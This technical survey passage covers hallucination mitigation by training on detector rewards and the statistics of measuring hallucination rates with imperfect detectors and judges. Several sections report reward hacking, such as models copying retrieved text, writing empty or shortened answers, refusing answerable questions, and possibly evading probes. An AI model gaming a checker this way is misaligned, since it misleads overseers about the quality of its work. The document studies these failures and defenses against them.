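The improvement is largest, in both relative terms and percentage points, when measured by the detector that vetted the training answers. GPT-4 Turbo shows the smallest relative drop only because it flagged half of the answers before training; in percentage points, the annotators found the smallest drop. By their count, the trained model wrote about 39 fewer bad answers out of 450, a difference too large to attribute to chance. So the training worked, but the relative gain measured by the detector was about one and a half times the gain the annotators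 found. A sample of human labels can help correct such figures.

GPT-4 Turbo wasn't an evaluator independent of the training either, since it wrote both the detector's training descriptions and the chosen answers. The human annotators were the only evaluators with no part in the training.

The penalty for shortened answers seems to have helped, but the evidence is limited. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the trained model's answers in 57.3% of comparisons and the original model's in 41.1%. The annotators preferred the trained model's answers in 40.8% and the original model's in 33.2%. Song and colleagues did not report how long the answers were before and after training.

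They also compared training with a simple pipeline in which the untrained generator tries once more if the detector flags its first answer. As judged by GPT-4 Turbo, 44.2% of the pipeline's RAGTruth answers contained hallucinations, compared with 41.3% of the trained model's. On 1,000 web questions, the rates were 38.8% for the pipeline and 37.9% for the trained model. These gaps amount to about 13 answers in the first test and 9 in the second, and either could be due to chance. The stronger argument for training is that regeneration takes up to twice as long and prevents the system from showing the first answer as it is being written, because it may have to withdraw it.

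Song and colleagues left the detector's score for regeneration out of their results because the detector triggers the second attempt, so its score isn't a fair measure of the outcome. The same concern applies to the trained model, whose detector score they do report, because the detector also decided which rewritten answers were good enough to train on. The bias is probably weaker there, since the trained model writes new answers that the detector hasn't filtered, but the gap between 38.5% and 25.3% suggests that some remains.

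### Probes as a reward

Reinforcement learning can require millions of scores, so the compute needed for each one matters. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) got their scores from probes, which take little compute because they only read a model's activations. The team, at the interpretability company Goodfire, trained Gemma 3 12B to find and correct its own errors in long answers about subjects such as law, medicine and history. The model answers from memory, without a source text.

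To create the labels, Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search extracted about 5 million claims from the model's answers and marked 22.9% of them as unsupported. Two probes learned to reproduce its output. One finds where each claim starts and ends, and the other estimates the probability that the claim is false.

When that probability reaches 0.7, the generator gets a separate prompt to reconsider the claim, which it can maintain, retract or correct. In one answer, the generator wrote that in 2005 the European Commission blocked Siemens from buying Alstom's railway signalling business. It then added that it was not aware of a blocked acquisition that year. Gemini graded this as a correct retraction because the real decision came in 2019. A full correction would have needed the right date.

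Two more probes, also trained on Gemini's grades, provide the reward:

- A correction earns the probability that it fixes the error, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95.
- A retraction earns the probability that it withdraws the right claim, scaled down by a factor of 0.65 because retracting is easier.
- A vague reply earns nothing, and an unreadable one loses 0.2.
- An adjustable penalty on retractions steers the model towards 60 corrections for every 40 retractions.

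A generator trained against a probe might change its activations so that the probe no longer detects its errors. Prasad and colleagues avoid this by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it reads the generator's text. The generator can then influence the reward only through the words it writes, though it could still find wording that misleads the probes.

#### What the 58% reduction consists of

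The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%. The table breaks this down, using averages over three training runs.

| Stage | Hallucinations per answer | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model on its own | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Trained model, with its corrections and retractions inserted into the answer | 9.6 | 35 points |
| Same answers, after subtracting the errors that the insertions resolve | 7.4 | 13 points |

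Only the first 10 points come from a generator that answers in a single pass. The rest requires running probes while the model answers. The figures also include choosing the best of 32 replies to each flagged claim, though a single reply did almost as well. The largest contribution comes indirectly, from the model making fewer errors in the text after a correction, perhaps because it has become more cautious.

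Much of this effect doesn't require reinforcement learning. The untrained model with the same probes and inserted replies achieves a reduction of about 31%, so training accounts for roughly 27 of the 58 percentage points. Ordinary fine-tuning on the graded corrections and retractions achieved a 39% reduction in a single run.

Training a generator on a poor detector's scores can do harm. An earlier version of the project used Gemma's own written judgements as the reward, and the trained model hallucinated more than before. Gemma's activations apparently contained better information about its errors than its written judgements did.

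#### Cost

Scoring the first 300 training steps with the probes cost about $3,818 in computing. Scoring them with Gemini directly would have cost at least $344,064, counting only the search fees for 9.8 million scores. This comparison omits the cost of training the reward probes, which required about 659,000 graded replies. At the same search price, grading those replies would add around $23,000 and reduce the saving on a first run from about 90-fold to about 13-fold. Later runs could reuse the probes without paying that cost again.

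#### The same grader at both ends

Gemini labelled the claims, graded the replies that trained the reward probes, and then scored the final answers with the same prompts and tools. If Gemini consistently misjudges some kind of claim, the probes learn the same mistake, the generator learns to produce what they wrongly reward, and the evaluation counts the result as an improvement. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that this setup makes most labels consistent by construction. They checked more than 500 examples by hand but report no error rate, and no other model or group of people scored the final answers.

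The results rule out some simple kinds of reward hacking. On its own, the trained model makes about as many checkable claims per answer as before (63.4, compared with 63.6), and its scores on general benchmarks barely change, apart from a two-point drop on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. However, the 58% reduction is in claims that Gemini labels false, and the true reduction could well be smaller.

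Training also made the model more likely to abandon true claims that the probes wrongly flagged. The untrained model kept these claims 29% to 44% of the time, but the trained model almost never did, because maintaining a claim earned no reward. Its harm rate, as defined earlier for repair, is close to 1. The 58% figure already includes this harm, since each spoiled claim counts as a new error. The damage is limited because about 85% of the flags are right. It would be much greater in a generator that seldom hallucinates, where most flags are false alarms.

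In about 3% of answers, a mistaken reply disrupted the rest of the text. When asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real court case, the model first corrected an error but later said it had never heard of the case. It then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had written.

### When copying earns the reward

A source-based detector can be right about nearly every sentence and still be a bad reward. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, demonstrated this with RAG systems. Their basic reward is the share of sentences in an answer that the retrieved passages support:

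R(y) = (1/n) · Σ 1[g(yₛ, P) ≥ 0.5]

The answer y has n sentences, P is the passages, and g is the probability that the passages support sentence yₛ, as estimated by the checker Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B. The bracket equals 1 if that probability is at least one half and 0 otherwise.

The easiest way to write a supported sentence is to copy one from the passages. Pham and colleagues call a sentence copied if at least half of its words are in runs of five or more words taken from the passages, and authored otherwise. According to human labels on RAGTruth, 12.2% of authored sentences contain an error, compared with 1.9% of copied ones.

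Let a be the share of authored sentences that the checker accepts, c the share of copied sentences that it accepts, and ρ the share of sentences that are copied. Then

R = a + ρ·(c − a).

On ASQA, a set of questions that call for long answers, the generator Qwen3.5-9B has a = 84.7% and c = 95.8%. Going from no copying to only copying would raise the reward by 11 points without making the model's own sentences any more reliable.

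Qwen3.5-9B learned this shortcut quickly. The next table shows its results on ASQA after Pham and colleagues trained it in different ways. A sentence is "empty" if the checker accepts it with only the question as evidence, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song. The last column shows the share of the expected short answers that appear in the model's text.

| Training | Reward | Copied words | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Expected answers found |
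|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Reward alone | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| Reward with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| Reward with copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8% |

Training the generator on the detector's score alone raised that score from 87.1 to 98.9, but it also shortened the answers from 74 words to 14 and nearly doubled the share of copied words. By the end, 81% of the answers contained no sentence that the generator had written itself. Llama-3.1-8B instead learned to write sentences such as "A film was made", which earned a reward of 99.8 but gave almost none of the expected answers.

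A second detector would not have revealed the problem. MiniCheck-Flan-T5, a checker that was not used in the training, accepted 82.5% of Qwen's authored sentences before training and 96.1% afterwards. But few authored sentences remained by then, and the checker's score did not reflect what the model had stopped writing. The problem was visible in answer length, copying and missing answers. Anyone who trains on a detector's score should record these at every checkpoint, along with refusals, because the shortcuts appear early. Qwen's answers had shrunk within the first quarter of training.

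Copying also increased under DPO, even when the two answers in each pair contained almost equal amounts of copied text. RAG-HAT's penalty for missing sentences would not prevent this, since a model can copy without writing less. The RAG-HAT study did not measure copying.

### Why the penalties moved the problem

The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, called a KL penalty, is a common defence against reward hacking. In theory, the best model under this penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

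π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. Pham and colleagues used β = 0.04. Suppose two answers were equally likely at the start, one with a reward of 1.0 and the other with 0.8. The better-scoring answer ends up about 150 times as likely, whether it is more accurate or merely copied. With β = 0.4 the ratio is only about 1.6, but a genuine improvement of the same size would then be just as weak. The penalty can't tell the two apart.

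The KL penalty kept Qwen's copying at its original level, but its answers became shorter and emptier, and refusals more than doubled. On the two Llama models, copying increased despite the penalty.

The copy penalty subtracts a small amount for each copied word, just enough to cancel the average advantage of copying. Under this penalty, Qwen copied much less but began refusing to answer. A statement that the passages lack the answer makes no factual claim about the subject, so the checker has little to reject. Across all models and test sets, 47% of the refusals under this penalty were on questions that the passages answered at least partly.

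A comparison of error rates alone would have favoured this model by a wide margin over every other method, but it declined to answer about 80% of the questions. Averaged over five test sets, 0.9% of the sentences it wrote were unsupported, compared with 4.7% for the untrained model.

### Credit for each sentence

Part of the problem is that GRPO gives every sentence in an answer the same advantage. Suppose the generator writes two answers, each with two supported sentences of its own. Answer A also has a copied sentence, and its reward is 1. Answer B instead has a third sentence that is unsupported, and its reward is 2/3. GRPO makes everything in A more likely, including the copied sentence, and everything in B less likely, including the two supported sentences. Deleting the unsupported sentence from B would raise its reward to 1, so the generator can also increase its reward by writing less.

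Among the sentences in the base models' answers whose likelihood GRPO would have changed, it would have made 72.0% of the copied ones more likely, close to the 75.5% for good authored ones.

Pham and colleagues' method, Authored-Sentence Credit, scores each sentence separately. A sentence that is copied, empty or unsupported gets a credit of 0. Any other sentence gets

credit = 1 − ln g / ln 0.5,

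where g is again the checker's probability of support. A probability of 0.6 earns a credit of 0.26, 0.9 earns 0.85, and 1 earns the full credit. The method then compares each sentence with all the sentences in all the answers to the same question. This is how the two methods treat the example, if the checker is certain about every supported sentence:

| Sentence | Advantage with GRPO | Advantage with sentence credit |
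|---|---|---|
| Answer A: two supported sentences of its own | +1 | +0.71 each |
| Answer A: copied sentence | +1 | −1.41 |
| Answer B: two supported sentences of its own | −1 | +0.71 each |
| Answer B: unsupported sentence | −1 | −1.41 |

Both changes matter. When the team scored sentences separately but still gave credit for copied and empty ones, the trained model copied more than the untrained model did. When they kept the new credit rule but scored whole answers, the error rate rose on four of the five test sets.

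The main evaluation used four generators and five test sets, three of which supplied no training questions. The judge was Gemma-4-31B, which comes from a different family than the checker and was not used in training. In the median case, the share of authored sentences without support fell by 38%. Answers also contained 46% more supported authored sentences as measured by MiniCheck-Flan-T5, so the models had not simply written less. Under AlignScore, another checker not used in training, the authored sentences scored as more reliable than before in 19 of the 20 combinations of generator and test set.

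The human check is smaller but more convincing. For 250 questions answered by Llama-3.1-8B, two annotators labelled one authored sentence per answer without knowing which model had written it. They found 33.2% of the original model's sentences unsupported and 24.8% of the trained model's, a relative drop of 25%. This is again a smaller improvement than a model found, as Gemma's figures for the same generator and test set show a drop of 38%.

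The annotators also compared 75 pairs of whole answers. They preferred the trained model's answer in 22 pairs and the original model's in 12, and rated the rest as ties. Two language-model judges found no difference in quality between these two models, but both ranked the models trained with KL and copy penalties below the original.

Pham and colleagues' method rewards supported sentences but not refusals, so the trained models refuse less often, even when they should. On questions that the passages don't answer and the original model had rightly declined, the judge usually preferred the refusal. The method also counts a close paraphrase as authored, though the trained models wrote fewer near-copies than the original models in most tests. For applications that need exact quotations, copying is acceptable and the simpler reward may be enough.

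### Rewards with more than one part

A developer can also reward other qualities directly. For answers written from memory, *Learning to Reason for Factuality* adds three terms:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ·log(1 + F) + μ·W

F is the number of claims in the answer that VeriScore marks as supported, and T is the total number of claims. W is 1 if a language-model judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards precision, the second rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance.

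The training score includes relevance because an answer can be precise and detailed about the wrong subject. In an early experiment, the model was asked who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

The next table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over six benchmarks. The last column is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original's.

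| Terms in the reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

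The model trained for precision and detail has the highest share of supported claims, but GPT-4o preferred its answers least often. It had learned to pad them with general statements that were true but irrelevant. Adding the relevance term mostly fixed this but lowered precision by a few points. The model that the paper presents as its main result gives detail no weight, so it uses only the precision and relevance terms.

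The researchers measured precision with the original VeriScore and trained with a faster version of the same method, so the metric is similar to the reward. The two versions use different models to extract and check claims, but they target the same kinds of claims and search for evidence in the same way. The preference figures come from a separate judge and are better evidence that the answers remained useful.

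### All or nothing

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, instead simplify the reward. A verifier compares the whole answer with retrieved web pages, and the reward is 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any. They argue that a graded score can rise because of small changes in style or random errors in checking, whereas a binary one gives no partial credit. Checking is also two to four times as fast as with VeriScore because the verifier reads the answer only once.

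Models trained with this reward made nearly as many correct claims in long answers as before, and far fewer false ones, although the reward might be expected to shorten answers even more than a graded one. If each claim is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, an answer with 5 claims is free of errors 77% of the time and one with 20 claims only 36%. A refusal contradicts nothing, so it always earns full reward. The method relies on a KL penalty to keep the model close to its original behaviour, and the results suggest that the penalty worked better here than in the RAG experiments.

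In the comparison on long answers, training with the binary reward reduced Qwen3-8B's share of incorrect claims from 76.2% to 45.8%, compared with 51.7% for a graded VeriScore reward and 66.9% for DPO. The two rewards differed more in their effect on general quality. Scores on AlpacaEval, which tests how well a model follows instructions, fell by 1.4% with the binary reward and 22.8% with the VeriScore reward. On short questions where the model could say that it didn't know, the binary reward reduced the share of wrong answers from 60.6% to 27.6%, largely because the model said this more often. When told to guess, it was about as accurate as before training.

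The evaluation is more independent than most because Qwen3-32B verified responses in training, while GPT-4.1 and its smaller version extracted and checked individual claims for the final measurement. The evidence on general ability is weaker than it looks, however, because the researchers stopped training whenever a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any of the benchmarks also used to report that ability. The reward also penalizes only contradictions, so a response can earn the full reward even if it invents details that the retrieved pages don't mention. RAGTruth's strict definition would count those details as hallucinations.

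### Training the detector as well

All the rewards so far come from a detector that stays fixed while the generator trains, so the generator can learn to exploit whatever the detector misses. RLAC (reinforcement learning with an adversarial critic, 2025) trains the generator and a critic together. The critic picks out the point in an answer most likely to be wrong, and an external validator checks only that point. The generator is rewarded if the point passes, and the critic is rewarded if it fails. This avoids checking every claim, and because the critic keeps training, it may learn to catch shortcuts that the generator has found.

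The validator remains fixed, though. If it accepts a false claim, the critic is not rewarded for flagging that claim, and training does not discourage the generator from making it.

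## Measuring the mitigated model with a detector

Many of the reductions in hallucination in the studies so far are differences between detector readings taken before and after mitigation. Detectors make errors, as do the screening tests epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is, and the same arithmetic works for both.

### From flags to a hallucination rate

As before, r is recall, f is the false alarm rate and p is the share of answers that really contain a hallucination. The share of answers that the detector flags, called the apparent rate, is

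apparent rate = r·p + f·(1 − p).

The first term counts the bad answers the detector catches, and the second counts its false alarms. For the detector that Mulakkayala and colleagues ran on RAGTruth, r is 0.785, f is 0.10 and p is 0.349, so the apparent rate is 33.9%. This is only one percentage point below the true rate because the detector's two kinds of mistake happen to nearly cancel. In every 100 answers, it misses 7.5 bad ones and wrongly flags 6.5 sound ones. With the same r and f, a generator that hallucinates in 5% of its answers would have an apparent rate of 13.4%.

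The right-hand side equals f + (r − f)·p, where r − f, known as Youden's J, is 0.685 here. If p changes by one point, the apparent rate changes by only 0.685 of a point, so a detector with constant error rates understates an improvement. If the true rate halved from 34.9% to 17.5%, the apparent rate would fall from 33.9% to 22.0%, or by about a third.

Solving the equation for p gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, named after the two researchers who published it for disease screening in 1978:

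p = (apparent rate − f) / (r − f).

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language-model judges. They estimate r and f from a calibration set, a smaller group of answers that people have also labelled. The corrected rate then has three sources of sampling error:

variance ≈ [ a(1 − a)/n + p²·r(1 − r)/m₁ + (1 − p)²·f(1 − f)/m₀ ] / (r − f)²

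Here a is the apparent rate among n scored answers, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of bad and sound answers in the calibration set. Scoring more answers shrinks only the first term. If hallucinations are rare, the third term matters much more than the second, so most of the labels should go to sound answers. Dividing by (r − f)² widens the margin of error when the detector is weak. At a J of 0.5, the margin is twice what the terms in the brackets alone would give.

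Sometimes it is better not to use the detector. Lee and colleagues compare the corrected estimate with a plain count of the same number of human labels, assuming that the detector can score unlimited answers for free. By their condition for beating the plain count, a detector that is equally accurate on bad and sound answers has to be right more than 85% of the time when half the answers are bad, and about 96% of the time when 5% are. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of model answers, met this condition.

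### Human labels on the model being measured

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) doesn't need r or f. People label a random sample of the model's own answers, and the detector scores both those answers and a much larger unlabelled set. The estimate is

estimated rate = detector's rate on unlabelled answers + (human rate − detector's rate on labelled answers).

Suppose the detector flags 15% of 10,000 unlabelled answers. Among 200 labelled answers, it flags 16%, while people find hallucinations in 20%. The detector's rate is 4 points too low on the labelled answers, so adding 4 points to the unlabelled rate gives an estimate of 19%.

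A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the detector counts:

estimated rate = human rate + λ·(detector's rate on unlabelled answers − detector's rate on labelled answers).

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it is the human rate alone. The method picks the λ that gives the estimate the smallest variance. For a poor detector that λ is close to 0, so the detector hardly worsens the estimate. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that even ordinary PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples, if the labelled answers are a random sample of the whole set.

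Lee and colleagues show that PPI is biased if the labelled answers hallucinate at a different rate from the others, as they would if the labels came from an older model. The Rogan–Gladen correction still works in that case, but only if the detector has the same r and f on both sets. PPI's requirement is easier to meet for a mitigated model, because researchers can draw the labelled answers at random from that model's output. Checking whether r and f have stayed the same would require labelling new answers anyway.

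A third approach may do better when there are very few labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates p, r and f together and restricts r and f to ranges that the labels make plausible. This adds a little bias but reduces variance. The mean squared error fell by up to about 9%, or about 30% when answers were also grouped by the judge's confidence.

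### Why a before-and-after comparison is harder

If r and f are the same before and after mitigation, f cancels out of the difference, and the true drop is the measured drop divided by J. For the Leiden detector, a measured drop of 10 points would then mean a true drop of 14.6 points. But mitigation may well change r and f.

The earlier example pairs the Leiden detector with a repair step that fixes 60% of the bad answers it flags. If repair did no harm, 18.5 out of 100 answers would still be bad. The detector would still flag 11.0 of these, and the other 7.5 are the ones it missed from the start. Its recall on the remaining bad answers would therefore be 11.0 out of 18.5, or 59%. Recall is lower than before repair, although the detector has not changed, because repair removes mainly the errors that the detector is good at finding.

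The table compares the apparent rate with the true rate. The middle column shows the apparent rate after the Rogan–Gladen correction, using the r and f from before mitigation. The last row is for a system that regenerates each answer until the detector passes it, which leaves the same 11.4% of bad answers as we calculated earlier for reranking.

| | Apparent rate | Corrected with the old r and f | True rate |
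|---|---|---|---|
| Before mitigation | 33.9% | 34.9% | 34.9% |
| After repair | 17.5% | 10.9% | 18.5% |
| After regenerating until the detector passes | 0% | −14.6% | 11.4% |

In the second row, the correction makes the estimate much worse, giving a drop of 24.0 points when the true drop is 16.4. The uncorrected drop is exactly right, but only because the example assumes that every answer that newly passes has been fixed. If repair had only reworded some of them, the apparent rate would still be 17.5% and the true rate would be higher.

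Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, gives a formula that separates the two effects:

apparent change = J·(true change) + (change in r)·p₁ + (change in f)·(1 − p₁)

J is the value from before mitigation, and p₁ is the true rate afterwards. The last two terms reflect a change in how well the detector works on the new answers rather than improvement. In the repair example, they account for 5.2 of the 16.4 points. Correcting with the old error rates also divides these terms by J, so the 5.2 points become an error of 7.6 points.

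Small gains are the least trustworthy, because when the true change is close to zero, nearly all of the change the detector measures comes from the formula's last two terms.

### Error rates that change with the model

Li tested this on 35 coding agents, language-model systems that fix software bugs. Three judges read the agents' fixes for 250 bugs and decided whether each one worked, and Li compared their verdicts with the results of the software's own tests. A judge that accepts a broken fix makes the same kind of mistake as a detector that passes an invented date, although judging fixes isn't hallucination detection.

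Li chose 20 pairs of older and newer versions in advance, which gave 60 combinations of judge and pair. In 32 of them, the judge's errors had shifted detectably between the versions. In eight, the judge's results showed a clear upgrade that the tests couldn't establish. The judges still ranked the 35 agents fairly well overall, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.79, so the difficulty was mainly with close comparisons. Reusing the old version's error rates to correct the new version's score raised the average error from 3.8 points to 19.5. The 19.5 figure is unstable because the correction was undefined in about a quarter of the resampled datasets, but the increase is consistent with the formula.

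The judges also accepted more broken fixes from the more capable agents, even when Li compared fixes for the same bug. The pattern held in a follow-up with eight configurations of another system, probably because a better agent's failures look more like successes. If the same is true of hallucinations, a detector's recall will fall as the generator improves, whatever the mitigation method.

The detector's false alarms can also change from one model to another. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) compares a detector of wrong numbers with human labels on a sample of 50. Six of the detector's seven false alarms were on the base model, which had copied figures correctly but written them in a form like "$X million" that the detector flagged. For a second type of error, eight of nine false alarms were on the base model. A fine-tuned model would therefore seem to hallucinate less even if it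 only wrote its numbers differently.

Rewriting may also make a surviving error harder to detect. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) planted 346 wrong numbers in financial notes and passed the notes through three more models that analysed, wrote up and reviewed them. GPT-4o, judging without the source documents, caught 72.0% of the errors in the original notes and 50.9% in the final text. Some of that fall is probably due to errors disappearing along the way, since only 60.7% of the planted errors were still in the final text of a similar pipeline run on a different model. But a wrong cost figure is clearly harder to check once it has become "significant cost headwinds".

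Re-running the detector on an old labelled benchmark won't reveal any of this. Li points out that such a test can show that the detector hasn't changed, but it doesn't include the new model's answers.

### A corrected comparison that pointed the wrong way

Comparing two models takes half as much labelling if only one model's answers are labelled. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, calls this shared calibration and shows that it can fail badly. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on multiple-choice questions with known answers. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the right choice.

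Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen on biology questions. The table shows the estimated difference in points, with 95% intervals. A negative number means that Qwen appeared better.

| Method | Models with human labels | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | None | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | Qwen only | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
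| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | Both | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++ | Both, same total as shared | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's, so the raw scores favoured the wrong model. Shared calibration couldn't correct this because it only divides the raw difference by J, which makes the difference larger but can't change its sign when J is positive. With the J of 0.38 measured on Qwen's answers, the difference went from −12.7 to about −33.

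Separate calibration avoided the confident mistake, but its intervals were too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction of the gap right but overestimated its size. Three of its four intervals exclude the true value, including those from two further runs with twice as many labels in the count of four. Fiedler used a single random split between labelled and test questions, so an unlucky split may partly explain these errors.

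Fiedler recommends checking two diagnostics before trusting a corrected comparison. The first is J for each model. For Gemma's biology answers, it was 0.09 with one judge and 0.18 with the other, which is close to guessing. The second is ΔJ, the difference in J between the models, with its confidence interval. In biology, the interval excluded zero for both judges, which is a clear warning against trusting the corrected comparison.

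Even good values don't guarantee an accurate comparison. On mathematics questions the two models were practically equal and the intervals for ΔJ included zero, yet shared calibration put Gemma behind by 8.9 and 5.7 points, and both intervals for the gap excluded a tie. ΔJ can also miss a change in the detector's behaviour caused by mitigation. If training makes a model's wording more cautious, the detector may flag fewer bad answers and fewer sound ones. Suppose r and f both fall by ten points. J doesn't change, but the apparent rate falls by ten points with no improvement in the answers. For this reason, r and f are worth comparing separately, as well as checking J.

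### RAG-HAT's figures recalculated

In the RAG-HAT study, Song and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on answers corrected with a detector's help. They published enough figures to try the Rogan–Gladen correction on a real mitigated model. Their detector had a precision of 87.3% and a recall of 80.8% on RAGTruth's test answers. About 34.9% of those answers contain hallucinations, which implies a false alarm rate of about 6.3% and a J of 0.745. They did not apply the correction, but the second row below shows the result it gives.

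| | Before training | After training | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, as published | 36.9% | 22.7% | 14.2 |
| Detector, corrected | 41.1% | 22.0% | 19.1 |
| Human annotators | 34.4% | 25.7% | 8.7 |

The correction moves the drop further from the human figure. Song and colleagues describe the automatic and human results as closely aligned, which is fair for each rate alone, since the detector is within 3 points of the annotators both times. But it is 2.5 points too high before training and 3.0 too low afterwards, so it overstates the drop by 5.5 points. For a comparison, it matters more that an evaluator's errors stay the same than that they are small. GPT-4 Turbo, which also scored the answers, gave rates 16.9 and 15.6 points above the human ones, but because those errors were similar, its drop of 10.0 points was close to the annotators' 8.7.

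Two changes in the detector's errors would fit the figures equally well. If its false alarm rate stayed at 6.3% and the annotators were right, its recall must have fallen from about 95% before training to 70% after, as one would expect if training mainly removed the errors the detector can catch. If recall instead stayed at 80.8%, the false alarm rate must have fallen from about 13.9% to 2.6%. This is also plausible, because the training answers toned down doubtful claims, which are the kind a detector might wrongly flag. Recall and the false alarm rate may also both have changed.

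*LUMINA* (2025) lists the models that generated RAGTruth's test answers, and none is a Qwen model. The detector's published recall and precision therefore come from other models' answers, and its error rates on Qwen may not have been 80.8% and 6.3% even before training. The annotators may also have missed errors or applied a slightly different standard from the people who labelled RAGTruth.

With only 450 answers per version, each human rate also has a sampling margin of about 4 points. Even if the false alarm rate is exactly right, the implied recall figures are uncertain by roughly 6 points before training and 11 after. The detector's drop and the annotators' drop differ by 5.5 points, but Song and colleagues don't report how often the detector and annotators disagreed about individual answers, which determines the margin on that gap. If they disagreed on a tenth of the answers, the margin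 is about 4 points and the gap is probably real, but if they disagreed on a fifth, the margin is nearly 6 points and the gap could be chance.

Readers could answer most of these questions from a two-by-two table of detector verdicts against human labels for each version. Anyone who already has human labels for the answers the detector scored can produce these tables without further labelling.

### When the reading is zero by construction

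Measurement is most circular when the system regenerates each answer until the detector passes it, because the same detector then gives a reading of zero however bad the generator is. The correction fails even with r and f measured on the delivered answers. The detector flags none of those answers, so r and f are both zero and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. PPI still works, but its detector terms are all zero, so it reduces to the human rate.

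Even one regeneration makes the detector greatly overstate the reduction in hallucinations. RAG-HAT's comparison pipeline allows one second attempt. The detector flags 36.9% of first answers, so if second attempts fail as often, it would flag about 14% of final answers (36.9% of 36.9%), a reduction of 63%. The reduction measured with GPT-4 Turbo was 13.8%. Second attempts at hard questions probably fail more often than 36.9% of the time, so the detector's actual figure would have been lower than 63%.

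A reading of zero can also come from how a team has connected its software. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examined an ordering assistant for a coffee brand in Singapore. A language model judged test conversations, and an automatic gate decided whether each one had passed. In one batch, people reading the transcripts found nine recurring problems, and the automatic checks had caught two of them. In a batch of 100 conversations, people confirmed 23 defects, but the gate had failed none of the conversations. Pooled over all batches, the share caught was about 18%.

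The judge had flagged many of the defects. In 125 of 220 conversations it wrote a note about a suspected bug, and 114 of those notes described problems with the shopping cart or with confirming an order. But its scoring form had only three categories, none of which fitted, so it scored 113 of the 114 under "brand voice". The gate did not use those scores anyway, only crashes and a few fixed checks. A builder who gets a suspiciously low rate should therefore read the detector's raw output before blaming the model behind it.

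Zhang and colleagues point out that no correction can recover the true rate when the detector flags nothing. Even when it flags some conversations, the true rate is still uncertain if recall is low. For example, when a detector with 20% recall flags 10% of conversations, the true rate is 50% with no false alarms and 33% with a false alarm rate of 5%.

The 18% is a rough figure. It comes from one product, counts recurring problems instead of single errors, and is based on conversations chosen to be difficult. Human review was also imperfect. When two people independently checked 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common.

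### A measurement protocol

The steps below assume that the team has the original system, the mitigated one and a budget for a few hundred human labels.

1. Choose the evaluator before mitigation starts and keep it out of everything else. It shouldn't trigger repairs, pick answers, label training data or help to set a threshold. A held-out evaluator can still be a poor one: three judges of the Leiden repairs put the benefit of deletion anywhere from 4 to 39 points. It is there to extend the human labels to more answers, and it can't replace them.

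2. Run both systems on the same new prompts and save exactly what the user would receive, including refusals and withheld answers. Mix the two sets of answers and remove anything that identifies the version. At least two people should then label them by one written definition, without seeing any detector's verdict.

3. Label enough prompts to detect the gain you expect. If mitigation fixes the answers to 15% of prompts and spoils 5%, the net gain is 10 points, and 300 prompts with both answers labelled measure it to within about 5 points. A detector may not reduce this number by much. In Li's study, adding the judges' verdicts to 80 labelled tasks narrowed the interval for a comparison by only 5%. Two versions of a system tend to fail on the same tasks, which leaves few differences for a judge to help with.

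4. Include answers that the detector passed. Ren argued that GPT-5's recheck of flagged answers shared no blind spot with the models it audited, because GPT-5 belongs to a different family, but that independence doesn't extend the audit to the passed answers. To estimate the rate from both groups, use

   true rate = (share flagged)·(share of flagged answers that are bad) + (share passed)·(share of passed answers that are bad).

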